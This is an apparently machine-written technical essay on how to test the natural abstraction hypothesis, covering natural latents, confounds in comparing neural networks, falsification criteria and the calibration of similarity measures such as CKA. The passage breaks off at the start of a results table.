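# Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis: confounds, controls and what would count against it

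## What the hypothesis says and why agreement between learners is ambiguous

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has a limited set of useful high-level summaries, and that very different learners, human and artificial, will come to use the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), set it out in a 2021 post called *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Researchers have since compared many neural networks with one another and found a good deal of agreement, but it is much less clear how far that agreement supports the hypothesis.

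The standard example is a gas in a closed box. A complete description would list the position and velocity of every one of an enormous number of molecules. But the molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about where they started grows until only the quantities that collisions conserve can be predicted. In Wentworth's version, which uses perfectly elastic balls instead of molecules, those quantities are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. For a simple gas, they determine the temperature and pressure, so someone who wants to know whether the box will burst can ignore the rest. Similarly, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting how the gearbox will move takes only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned.

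An abstraction here is a summary of a system that keeps what some predictions need and drops the rest. Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts. *Abstractability* is the claim that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries. Later writers have subdivided these claims further, but even these three can fail separately. For example, such summaries might exist without people using them, or people and networks might share concepts that don't capture the information that matters far away.

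The hypothesis matters for alignment because people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum states that make them up. If it is true, developers can expect to find human concepts inside a capable AI system and can use them to specify goals. If it is false, a system may use concepts that its developers can neither interpret nor correct.

The direct test would simulate a physical system in detail, compute which information reaches its distant parts, and check whether people recognize the result. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth reported that the obvious way to compute this was intractable for systems of any complexity. Most of the evidence people now cite comes from comparing learners instead.

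### The basic terms

A learner is any system that forms a model from data or experience, such as a neural network, an animal or a person. Its representation of an input, such as a photograph, is the internal activity that encodes that input. In a neural network, this activity is a long list of numbers. A feature is a direction in that activity, or a single unit of the network, that responds to one recognizable property of the input, such as a curved edge. A latent variable is a quantity that a learner infers, rather than observes directly, to explain what it observes. One example is the bias of a loaded die, which can't be seen but explains why some numbers come up more often than others.

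Training a network usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. The random seed is the number that fixes those choices. Many different networks will fit the same data equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner more likely to reach one of these solutions than the others, and it can come from the architecture (how the network's parts are connected) or from the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Capacity is how much a learner can represent, given its size, data and computation.

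From here on, convergence means that separately trained learners agree in what they represent, though the numbers they use to represent it rarely match. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that networks with different random seeds arrange inputs similarly but use different coordinates, like two maps of one city drawn with north in different directions.

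### Why natural abstractions would produce agreement

Two learners can make identical predictions and share no internal structure. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gave the extreme case of a system that could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and behave optimally with only noise in between. So good performance alone doesn't explain why learners' representations agree.

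Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out one such explanation mathematically. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a system and divide it into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that once its value is known the parts are independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

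Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, if and only if hers can also be recovered from either part alone. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, then its value is something the two parts share, and everything they share passes through Bob's variable too. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so each must determine Alice's.

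A natural latent is a latent variable that makes the parts of a system independent once it is known and that can be recovered from any single part. The temperature of a gas qualifies, at least approximately, because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same reading and the molecules in distant chunks are otherwise unrelated. The theorem also holds when these conditions are met only approximately, which matters because exact cases are rare.

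This is a good reason to expect agreement wherever natural latents exist. It doesn't predict what any particular network will do, because it assumes that the learners already have latent variables of the required kind and already agree on how to divide the system. *Natural Latents* cites three pieces of evidence that real learners converge: babies pick up a word from a handful of examples, neural networks contain human-readable structure, and parts of one network can be successfully grafted onto another. All three are observations of agreement, which could have other causes.

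### Four cases

Learners may agree or disagree whether or not the hypothesis is true.

| | Natural abstractions exist and learners come to use them | No natural abstractions behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Learners agree** | Two networks that predict the behavior of a gas both come to encode temperature, because little else about the molecules matters at a distance. | Two networks learn from the same photographs, or two peoples look at the sky with the same kind of eyes, and both pick up the same groupings. |
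| **Learners disagree** | A large network encodes both temperature and pressure; a small one runs out of capacity and encodes only one of them. | Nothing in the world favors one way of dividing up the material, and each learner settles on its own. |

Constellations show how convincing the top right-hand case can look. *Perceptual grouping explains similarities in constellations across cultures* (Kemp, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) compiled 605 star groups from 27 cultures and found that 28% recur across cultures, including Orion's Belt, the Big Dipper and the Southern Cross. A simple model that joins stars using only their brightness and apparent closeness in the sky captured 98% of the recurring groups. The criterion was lenient, because partial matches counted and the model could use its best setting for each group, but the broad result is hard to dismiss. The cultures that the model fits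 well come from many parts of the world, so common descent or borrowing is unlikely to explain everything. People agree on the Southern Cross because they share a visual system and a viewing position. Its stars lie at different distances from Earth and would not form a cross if seen from elsewhere in the galaxy.

The same catalog contains the Pleiades, which really are a cluster of stars held together by gravity. Agreement about the Pleiades looks the same in the data as agreement about the Southern Cross.

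How much agreement we find depends on what we compare. Kemp and colleagues looked at which stars people group together and left out the lines they draw between them. *The network signature of constellation line figures* compares the lines across 56 sky cultures and reports high diversity in most regions of the sky.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) generalizes this kind of case into a rival to Wentworth's view, modeled on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, look nothing like them. In the same way, learners with similar sensors, surroundings and training may arrive at similar concepts, and a change in any of these could undo the match. The post's example is an image classifier that labels apples as people do, but confidently labels one a toaster when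 someone adds a barely visible pattern to the picture. On this account the convergence is real, but it is evidence about the learners as much as about the world.

### How far agreement should move belief

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second:

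likelihood ratio = P(agreement | hypothesis true) / P(agreement | hypothesis false)

Multiplying the odds one gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that someone gives the hypothesis a 50% probability, which is odds of 1 to 1, and then compares two networks trained on the same data. The probability that the networks agree is 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and still 0.8 if it is false, since the shared data would produce agreement anyway. Seeing them agree multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the probability rises only to 1.125/2.125, about 53%.

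Now suppose the experimenter removes the shared data and other common causes, so that agreement has a probability of only 0.2 if the hypothesis is false. The ratio becomes 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the same observation raises belief to about 82%.

Testing more networks of the same kind adds little evidence if they all learned from the same data. That one common cause accounts for every agreement, so the tenth agreeing pair adds almost nothing to the first. Treating ten such pairs as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 each, would wrongly raise belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 76%.

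### Controls as ways of lowering the 0.8

A confound is a cause other than natural abstractions that would produce the same result. Each control removes one confound, which makes agreement less likely if the hypothesis is false. Changing only the random seed is a weak control because the data, architecture, optimizer and objective (the score that training is meant to improve) stay the same.

The most obvious confound is the data. James Betker of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2024), said that practically all sufficiently large networks trained on the same dataset for long enough converge to the same point, regardless of architecture or optimizer. This is a practitioner's impression, given without measurements. But if it is even roughly right, comparing different architectures on one dataset barely changes the 0.8. Using several datasets may not be enough either. *An Ontology of Representations: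 Limits of Universality* (2026) points out that satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all come from human instruments, aimed at things people had decided were worth measuring.

Betker's view is incomplete, because architecture also produces similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. An untrained network has not learned any natural abstractions, so architecture alone can produce a high score. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models from one architectural family resembled each other more than any of them resembled a model built differently, and that by CKA the family predicted similarity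 better than the training organization or data source did. A second measure did not separate same-family pairs from the others. The paper concludes that its results cannot distinguish between shared data, shared architecture and a deeper convergence, which seems right given what was varied.

Learners may also agree because of how they are trained. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, in a simplified class of networks, a bias in the usual optimizer produces similar representations. For more realistic networks, it leans towards structure in the data as the explanation. That is closer to Wentworth's view, but the structure can still come from the choices of whoever collected the data.

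The reported agreement still appears to be real, though its cause remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that vision and language models agree on which inputs are related, even after a correction for misleading scores, and that this agreement generally grows with capacity.

A control can also make the learners too different. A network that learns about gases and one that learns about chess share no data, but they also have no common abstractions to find. Agreement is then improbable whether or not the hypothesis is true, and the likelihood ratio moves back towards 1. The learners have to learn about the same part of the world in different ways.

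Good controls also make disagreement more informative. In the uncontrolled experiment, disagreement has a probability of 0.1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, so it lowers belief from 50% to 33%. In the controlled experiment the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, so belief drops to 11%. Disagreement is this informative only if the learners are capable of learning the abstraction. If they were so small that they would disagree half the time even if the hypothesis were true, and still 80% of the time if it were false, disagreement would lower belief only to about 38%. A sceptic who reports that result as a refutation overstates weak evidence, as does a proponent who counts agreement between two networks trained on the same photographs as confirmation.

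## Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

Disagreement between learners can count against the natural abstraction hypothesis only if the hypothesis specifies which learners it covers and what they should agree on. The usual wording leaves both open. *Natural Abstraction*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, repeats Wentworth's original claim that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same concepts. In a set of slides, Wentworth instead wrote "a wide range" and made the claim only for most human concepts. Other versions use "most cognitive systems".

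None of these phrases specifies a set of learners or a way to count them. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on the behavior of a gas and finds no trace of temperature inside it. A defender can answer that the hypothesis is about most learners and that this network is an exception. The defender can say the same about every later network that fails the test, because nobody has fixed how many exceptions "most" allows or which population of learners it refers to.

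This defense also prevents agreement from counting as evidence for the hypothesis. In the controlled experiment of the previous section, disagreement had a probability of 0.1 if the hypothesis was true and 0.8 if it was false. A defender who refuses to count disagreement as evidence is in effect raising the 0.1 to 0.8. Because the learners must either agree or disagree, the probability of agreement if the hypothesis is true then falls from 0.9 to 0.2, which is also its probability if the hypothesis is false.

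A testable version of the hypothesis specifies which learners it covers, what share of them must fit it, and what information those learners must contain. For example, an experimenter might claim that among networks that predict one region of a gas from another as well as a physicist's model does, at least 90% contain enough information to recover the temperature to within one degree. The numbers are arbitrary, but once they are fixed, finding enough accurate networks that lack this information would refute the claim.

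Wentworth has partly specified which learners the hypothesis covers. By 2023 the working hypothesis was that natural abstractions appear in "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", meaning systems with many interacting parts that improve by small steps, as animals do through evolution and neural networks do through training. This excludes hand-written programs but includes almost everything anyone would want to test, and it doesn't specify in what share of these systems the abstractions must appear.

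### Four sub-claims

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in a long review of Wentworth's work, broke the hypothesis into parts that can fail one at a time. They set aside the background claim that the universe allows good summaries at all, and divided the claim about learners into four:

- **1a.** Most learners use subsets of the same abstractions.
- **1b.** The set of these abstractions is roughly discrete.
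- **1c.** Most general-purpose learners can acquire all of them.
- **1d.** People and machine learning models are among the learners that use them.

Claim 1a requires only that the abstractions learners track all come from one fairly small pool. One learner may track how fast a gear turns, another its temperature and a third its mass, while none of them tracks the thermal jiggling of one particular atom. Two learners could draw on entirely different parts of the pool, so a single pair that disagrees can't refute 1a. If 1a is true, the number of different abstractions should level off as an experimenter adds learners. It would be evidence against 1a if the hundredth learner added as many new abstractions as the second did.

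Claim 1b is easiest to see with the gear. Call its rotational velocity ω and its temperature T. A learner could track ω and T, but it could also track a single mixed quantity

ω^α · T^β

for any choice of the numbers α and β. Sliding α and β gives a continuous family of summaries, each of which keeps slightly different information. According to 1b, learners don't spread out along this family. They use rotation and temperature, and the mixtures in between stay empty. The claim says "roughly" because learners with different needs may use slightly different versions of an abstraction, but the differences should be too small for one abstraction to shade into the next.

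There is good reason to expect this of a learner that has to answer many kinds of question. The speed of the next gear along depends on ω, whatever the temperature, and whether the gear will burn someone's hand depends mostly on T. A mixture such as ω · T answers neither question, because a value of 600 could mean two turns a second at 300 kelvin or one and a half at 400 kelvin. But a learner with only one task might do better with a mixture. The oil film between the teeth of two gears gets thicker with speed and thinner with heat, so a device that only has to predict whether the film will hold could use a single number that combines speed and temperature. Claim 1b is therefore plausible for broad learners and probably false for narrow ones.

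Claim 1c is about whether a learner can easily learn a concept, not whether it already has it. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from very few examples. We can therefore test 1c by teaching a learner a new concept and counting the examples it needs. A natural abstraction should take far fewer than an arbitrary category of the same complexity. Looking inside a learner for a concept it has never needed doesn't test 1c. Chan, Lang and Jenner caution that a larger learner may track things in more detail than a smaller one can.

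Claim 1d covers Wentworth's human-compatibility and extends it to machines. It allows for natural abstractions that people don't use. It can also fail for people alone or for machines alone, for example if different networks converge on concepts that people don't share.

### The pixel game and the charge of triviality

In a November 2024 post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argued that if two learners turned out not to share their abstractions, defenders of the hypothesis could always blame some difference between the learners instead of accepting a refutation. Harwood, then on a fellowship in agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), identified four such differences.

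Two systems can have different concepts because their sensors, environments, constraints or goals differ. If a system with a color camera has a concept of blue, and an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera doesn't, the cameras explain the difference. Someone who has lived on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop because of their environment. Harwood invented a small game to separate the effects of constraints and goals.

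The board is a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each black or white. The player sees all 36 pixels, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the color of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player gets one point for every black pixel in the top half and one for every white pixel in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern.

Suppose two systems learn to play perfectly. The first can have a program of any length, and it learns a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. Training penalizes the second for long programs, and it learns to divide the squares into a top half and a bottom half, with one rule for each. The second system has an abstraction that the first lacks, although both observe the same board and have the same goal.

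To vary the goal, Harwood kept the pressure for short programs and changed the score. System A plays the original game. System B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. A should learn "top half" and "bottom half", and B should learn "rim" and "middle". Each half of the board contains ten rim squares and eight middle squares, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help in guessing whether it is on the rim. Harwood did not train any of these systems, but the predictions seem right.

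To account for all four cases, a defender of the hypothesis has to say that learners will converge if they have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood pointed out that this is close to what the post calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that learners converge if they are exactly the same. Nobody would dispute that, but it wouldn't help us understand an AI system unlike ourselves.

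### Wentworth's reply

In a comment on Harwood's post, Wentworth accepted only one of the four provisos in full, that learners need mostly the same environment. He said they don't need similar sensors, though the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts once people could build instruments. Another commenter similarly pointed out that the deaf and blind person in Harwood's example could learn to follow speech by touching the speaker's face.

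Wentworth rejected the provisos about constraints and goals. He called a failure to converge across different pressures and goals "one of the most canonical things which would falsify NAH" (the natural abstraction hypothesis). This holds only if the goals and constraints reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and the learner actually achieves them. A weaker learner will use only some of the natural abstractions, and its sensors and goals will influence which. Even then, the hypothesis predicts that learners will draw their abstractions from a discrete set rather than a continuum.

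An agent's goals should have little effect on which abstractions it learns, for two reasons. First, someone who cares only about where one molecule in a box of gas will be in a minute can predict this no better than someone who tracks only temperature, pressure and volume, because collisions scramble everything else. Second, agents with unusual final goals tend to share intermediate goals. In a game that reveals its winning condition only near the end, every player has reason to gather resources and information early on.

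Wentworth claims that a system could do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but that it would need exponentially more computation or data. This difference is hard to see in the pixel game because the board is so small. Thirty-six rules are manageable, but on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 the same strategy would take a million rules, while the short program would still need two.

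The game also lacks the structure a fair test would need. Its starting pattern is random, so no part of the board carries information about any other part, and an abstraction of the board would have nothing to summarize. As one commenter observed, "top half" and "rim" are features of the scoring rules. If both systems played on the same board, each would have to predict the other's moves and so would have a reason to learn the other's grouping. One could make the game a real test by adding structure to the board, such as regions whose pixels tend to match, then covering part of the board and announcing the scoring rule only at the end. If the hypothesis is right, systems trained under different families of scoring rules should all come to represent the regions. If they played well without doing so, that would count against the hypothesis.

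I think the reply rescues the hypothesis from triviality, but it puts a lot of weight on the words "general-purpose".

According to Wentworth, full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If generality is defined this way, 1c can have no counterexample, because a learner that can't acquire these abstractions doesn't count as general. An experimenter therefore has to measure capability some other way, such as by the score on a broad set of tasks chosen before anyone looks inside the learners.

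Harwood's objection about honeybees also still holds. Bees dance to tell other bees where to find nectar, and it took people who particularly wanted to understand bees years of study to work out what the dance means. Even if a defender counts this as convergence between very different learners, it hardly happened "naturally". The example supports 1c at most, and perhaps not even that, given how long it took. It doesn't support the claim that learners come to use the same abstractions by default. Experimenters should decide in advance which of these claims they are testing, because inspecting a learner tests which abstractions it uses, while teaching it tests which ones it can acquire.

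Harwood also passed on a suggestion from Alex Altair, another participant in the fellowship, for making "similar" precise. Small changes to a learner's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and large changes in abstractions might require exponentially different goals. This would make the hypothesis quantitative, but it may conflict with 1b. If abstractions are discrete, a gradual change of goal should have no effect on them at first and then change them abruptly. If they instead change smoothly with the goal, Altair's version could be true while 1b is false. An experimenter could test which happens by changing a game's scoring rule in small steps and retraining the learner after each.

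### The natural latent conditions

So far "abstraction" has remained an informal word, and two experimenters could disagree about whether a network has one. The natural latent conditions of Wentworth and Lorell replace it with something measurable. The first, mediation, is the equation in the previous section that makes the parts X₁ and X₂ independent once the latent variable Λ is known. The second, redundancy, requires that either part alone reveals Λ:

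Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Each condition also has an approximate version, with mediation first:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε₁

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε₂ and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε₂

Here I is the information, in bits, that one part still carries about the other once Λ is known, and H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once one part is known. The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ are zero in the exact case.

The central theorem concerns two latent variables that may belong to different learners. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact case has a short proof. Both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) equal Λ′. Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it can't vary. So once Λ is known, Λ′ is fixed. In the approximate case the errors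 add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so ε₁ is zero. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about the other's majority. The theorem therefore implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, out of a possible 1 bit. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

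Applied to learners, this gives the previous section's guarantee that Alice's natural latent is a function of any latent variable Bob might use to explain what the parts share. If Bob's latent is also natural, each is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information.

The guarantee doesn't cover how Bob stores the information. His latent variable could be a complete record of X₁ that contains the temperature only implicitly. A network like this could score low on similarity to Alice's without violating the theorem, and a simple method of reading its activity might miss the temperature.

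The gear also shows that the theorem determines which information learners share, but not whether they divide it into rotation and temperature, as 1b requires. Let X₁ and X₂ be two pieces of the gear. The mixture ω · T satisfies redundancy, because either piece reveals it, but fails mediation, because it doesn't determine the temperature the pieces share. The pair (ω, T) satisfies both conditions, but so does (ω · T, ω / T), since each pair can be calculated from the other. Other choices of parts can separate rotation from temperature. Meshed gears at unrelated temperatures share only their rotation, and a gear and its stationary housing may share only their temperature. Whether there are enough such pairings to make 1b true is an empirical question.

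### What an experiment can refute

An experiment can refute the claim that the world and real learners meet the theorem's conditions, but it can't refute the theorem itself. If someone reported two learners that met all the conditions and still had unrelated natural latents, we should conclude that the measurements were wrong.

A system may have no natural latent. Suppose the heights of fathers and sons follow a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Each height carries information about the other, but no quantity except a constant can be determined with certainty from the father's height alone and also from the son's alone, so there is no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell state that natural latents do not always exist, even approximately.

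A constant, such as the number 7, always satisfies redundancy, because nobody needs to look at either part to know it. Its mediation error equals the information that the parts share, about 0.21 bits for these heights. An experimenter who allowed an error of 0.25 bits could therefore declare 7 a natural latent. To prevent this, the tolerance has to be well below the information that the parts share, and the experimenter has to set it before looking at the results.

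The choice of parts needs the same discipline, because an experimenter who tries many divisions and reports only the one that worked has not tested the hypothesis. A single atom from a dog could equally have come from a cat, so "dog" fails redundancy if the parts are atoms. It does much better if each part is large enough to contain DNA. Wentworth thinks physics favors dividing things into separate patches of space, because influences travel locally. That is reasonable, but physicists also describe a group of particles by its center of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is not a division into patches. The size of the parts also affects the error. For 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two parts, because the error bound is poor when each roll is a separate part.

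Real learners may also fail to meet the conditions. They may make different predictions, or have nothing inside them that plays the role of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that minds will tend to use natural latents, and say that this question was not their main focus. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it should appear in learners that have to make predictions from a limited amount of stored information. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it should appear in learners that have to make predictions when some of their inputs are unreliable. Narrowing a network's middle layer, or hiding random parts of its input during training, should therefore make natural latents easier to find inside it. If neither did, that would count against the argument.

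Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies models with hidden states that take in actions and produce observations, and asks whether two that behave almost identically must have similar structure. In general they need not, because models with very different internals can reproduce some simple behaviors. But if the states are vectors and the updates are linear, then for a large class of behaviors, all the smallest models of sufficiently similar behavior map approximately onto a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behavior. A similar result holds, under some mild extra assumptions, for models in which the last state, action and observation determine the next state. Earlier experiments had found some signs of this last kind of structure in neural networks, but Cifuentes knew of none that had found the linear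 kind. Both results are proven, but they apply to a trained network only if it contains a model of one of these two kinds.

### Falsification criteria

Some excuses for a failed prediction are legitimate. If a spider never learns what Bulgaria is, that reflects the spider's limits and isn't evidence against the hypothesis. But an excuse is a claim about the learner or its surroundings, and it can be tested. A defender who blames limited capacity, for instance, is predicting that a larger learner will succeed, which needs separate experiments to check. If that prediction fails too, the original failure counts fully against the hypothesis.

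The table lists these commitments for each sub-claim, and its last row covers the claim that the world contains natural latents. The row for 1c contains Wentworth's canonical falsifier, with capability measured by performance so that the excuse can't be true by definition.

| Claim | Observation against it | Available excuse | What the excuse predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1a.** Learners use subsets of the same abstractions | Each new learner adds abstractions that no earlier one had, and the total does not level off. | The learners came from different environments. | The total levels off when the same kinds of learner train in one environment. |
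| **1b.** The set is roughly discrete | Learners that model a gear spread out evenly over mixtures of rotation and temperature. | Each learner had one narrow job, for which one mixture was enough. | With a wider range of tasks, the same learners move to rotation and temperature themselves. |
| **1c.** General learners can acquire all of them | Two learners with different goals do equally well on a broad set of tasks in one environment, but one cannot acquire an abstraction that the other uses. | That learner is not general enough, and the tasks failed to show it. | It does worse on new tasks that depend on the abstraction, and acquires it as its capacity and training increase. |
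| **1d.** People are among these learners | Networks trained in very different ways share a concept that people do not have. | People have never needed the concept. | People learn it from a few examples once they have a use for it. |
| **1d.** Machine learning models are among these learners | Networks predict some part of the world as well as people do, but contain no information from which a common human concept can be recovered. | The concept reflects human biology or culture more than the world. | People from other cultures, or other animals, also lack the concept or draw its boundaries differently. |
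| **Natural latents exist** | No variable meets both conditions within tolerances set in advance. | The experimenter divided the system into the wrong parts. | A rule for choosing the parts, fixed before seeing new data, produces natural latents in other systems of the same kind. |

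## Choosing a similarity measure and finding its zero point

To apply these criteria to neural networks, we need to measure how similar two representations are. Two networks rarely use the same coordinates and may have different numbers of units, so researchers show both the same inputs and compare how each network arranges them. The score means little until we know what two unrelated networks would get, since they can score 0.8 out of 1 on one of the most popular measures.

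### Two measures

Record the first network's activity in a table X, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Do the same with the second network to get Y. Linear CKA, the standard version of centered kernel alignment, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator grows when units in one network vary together with units in the other, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. CKA can equivalently be computed from the similarities between inputs. Each network's list of similarities contains the inner product of each input's row with every input's row, including its own, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

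Mutual nearest neighbors uses only the order of the distances. For each input i, find the k inputs closest to it in each network, and call these sets N_X(i) and N_Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbors that the two sets have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Rotating all of a network's activity, or multiplying it by a constant, changes neither CKA nor the neighbor score. The neighbor score also stays the same under any distortion that keeps each input's nearest neighbors the same, even if the distances to them change. CKA depends on the distances between inputs, and large distances affect it most.

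CKA and the neighbor score can differ widely when networks agree only on something coarse. For example, two networks might both place 500 cat photographs far from 500 truck photographs but arrange the pictures within each group at random. CKA will be close to 1, but the neighbor score with k = 10 will be about 10/499, or 0.02, because a cat's ten neighbors in each network are effectively a random sample of the other 499 cats.

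Both scores can also be low for networks that contain the same information. Suppose two networks each store only a gear's rotation and temperature, which vary independently. In one network the rotation signal varies three times as widely as the temperature signal, and in the other the reverse is true. CKA is then 18/82, or 0.22, and the neighbor score is around 0.4, even though rescaling the two columns would turn either representation into the other. Whether that should count as disagreement depends on the claim being tested.

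### Width and depth

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores than small ones even when their representations are no more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to two artifacts, one from width (units per layer) and one from depth (number of layers).

The width artifact appears even in pure noise. Fill X and Y with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, and let both tables have d columns. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, so its square averages n. There are d² entries, which gives

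‖XᵀY‖² ≈ n·d²

In XᵀX, the d entries on the diagonal are each about n, and the roughly d² entries off the diagonal have squares that average n. So

‖XᵀX‖² ≈ d·n² + d²·n = n·d·(n + d)

The same holds for Y, so the denominator of CKA is also about n·d·(n + d). Dividing gives

CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks that are 1,000 units wide have a CKA score of about 0.5. At a width of 4,000, the score is about 0.8. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, so in both networks each input resembles only itself, and this shared pattern raises the score. Many studies use about 1,000 inputs, but using 100,000 would lower the score at a width of 4,000 to about 0.04.

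The formula is only a guide for real networks, whose activity varies much more in some directions than in others. That usually makes the chance score lower than the width alone would suggest, but the artifact remains. When Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of vision networks from the same family on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to beat chance rose with the pair's combined width (a correlation of 0.88). The artifact also occurs when two networks really do agree. Gröger and colleagues proved that if two networks share a signal partly hidden by noise, CKA on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as width grows, whatever its true value.

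The neighbor score barely has this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbors in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbors in the other, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.01 at any width.

Depth inflates scores through selection. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 32 layers offer 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. In general, Gröger and colleagues showed that for M pairs with average chance score μ and spread σ, the expected best score is at most

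μ + C·σ·√(log M)

where C is a constant. This is an upper limit, and neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller. It is also slow. If σ were 0.01, going from 12 layers to 32 would add less than 0.01 to the best score, which is little next to the effect of width. But deep networks tend to be wide as well, so the two artifacts usually push in the same direction.

### Calibrating by shuffling

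Instead of calculating the chance score, an experimenter can measure it by breaking the link between the two networks' inputs. The procedure of Gröger and colleagues works for any similarity measure:

1. Choose the number to report, such as the highest CKA over all layer pairs, and a significance level α, usually 0.05.
2. Compute that number for the real data. Call it s.
3. Shuffle the rows of the second network, so that its response to a photograph of a dog might now sit beside the first network's response to a bridge. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
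4. Recompute every layer pair and take the highest score again. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 200 times with new shuffles.
5. Sort the shuffled scores together with s. The threshold τ is the value 95% of the way up the list, which with 200 shuffles is the 191st of 201.
6. Report the calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)). It is 0 for anything at or below the threshold and 1 for perfect agreement.
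7. Report a p-value as well: one plus the number of shuffled scores that are at least s, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. A study with many pairs of networks then has to correct for the number of tests.

Step 4 has to repeat the search for the best layer, because calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the highest result leaves some of the depth artifact.

Calibration can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, two networks 1,000 units wide have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.51, while two networks 4,000 units wide have a CKA of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.81. The calibrated scores are 0.09/0.49 = 0.18 for the narrow pair and 0.03/0.19 = 0.16 for the wide pair. After calibration, the narrow pair is slightly more similar, although its raw score is much lower.

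The shuffle assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If some are frames from the same video, the experimenter has to shuffle whole videos, or shuffle only within each one. A positive calibrated score shows only that the two networks' representations are related. It includes any agreement from shared data or architecture, so a test also needs baselines such as untrained networks.

### What survives calibration

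In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. The best-known evidence for it is that better language models arrange captions more similarly to how vision models arrange the matching images. Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. For each similarity measure, they calculated how closely the score tracked the language model's capability.

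| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
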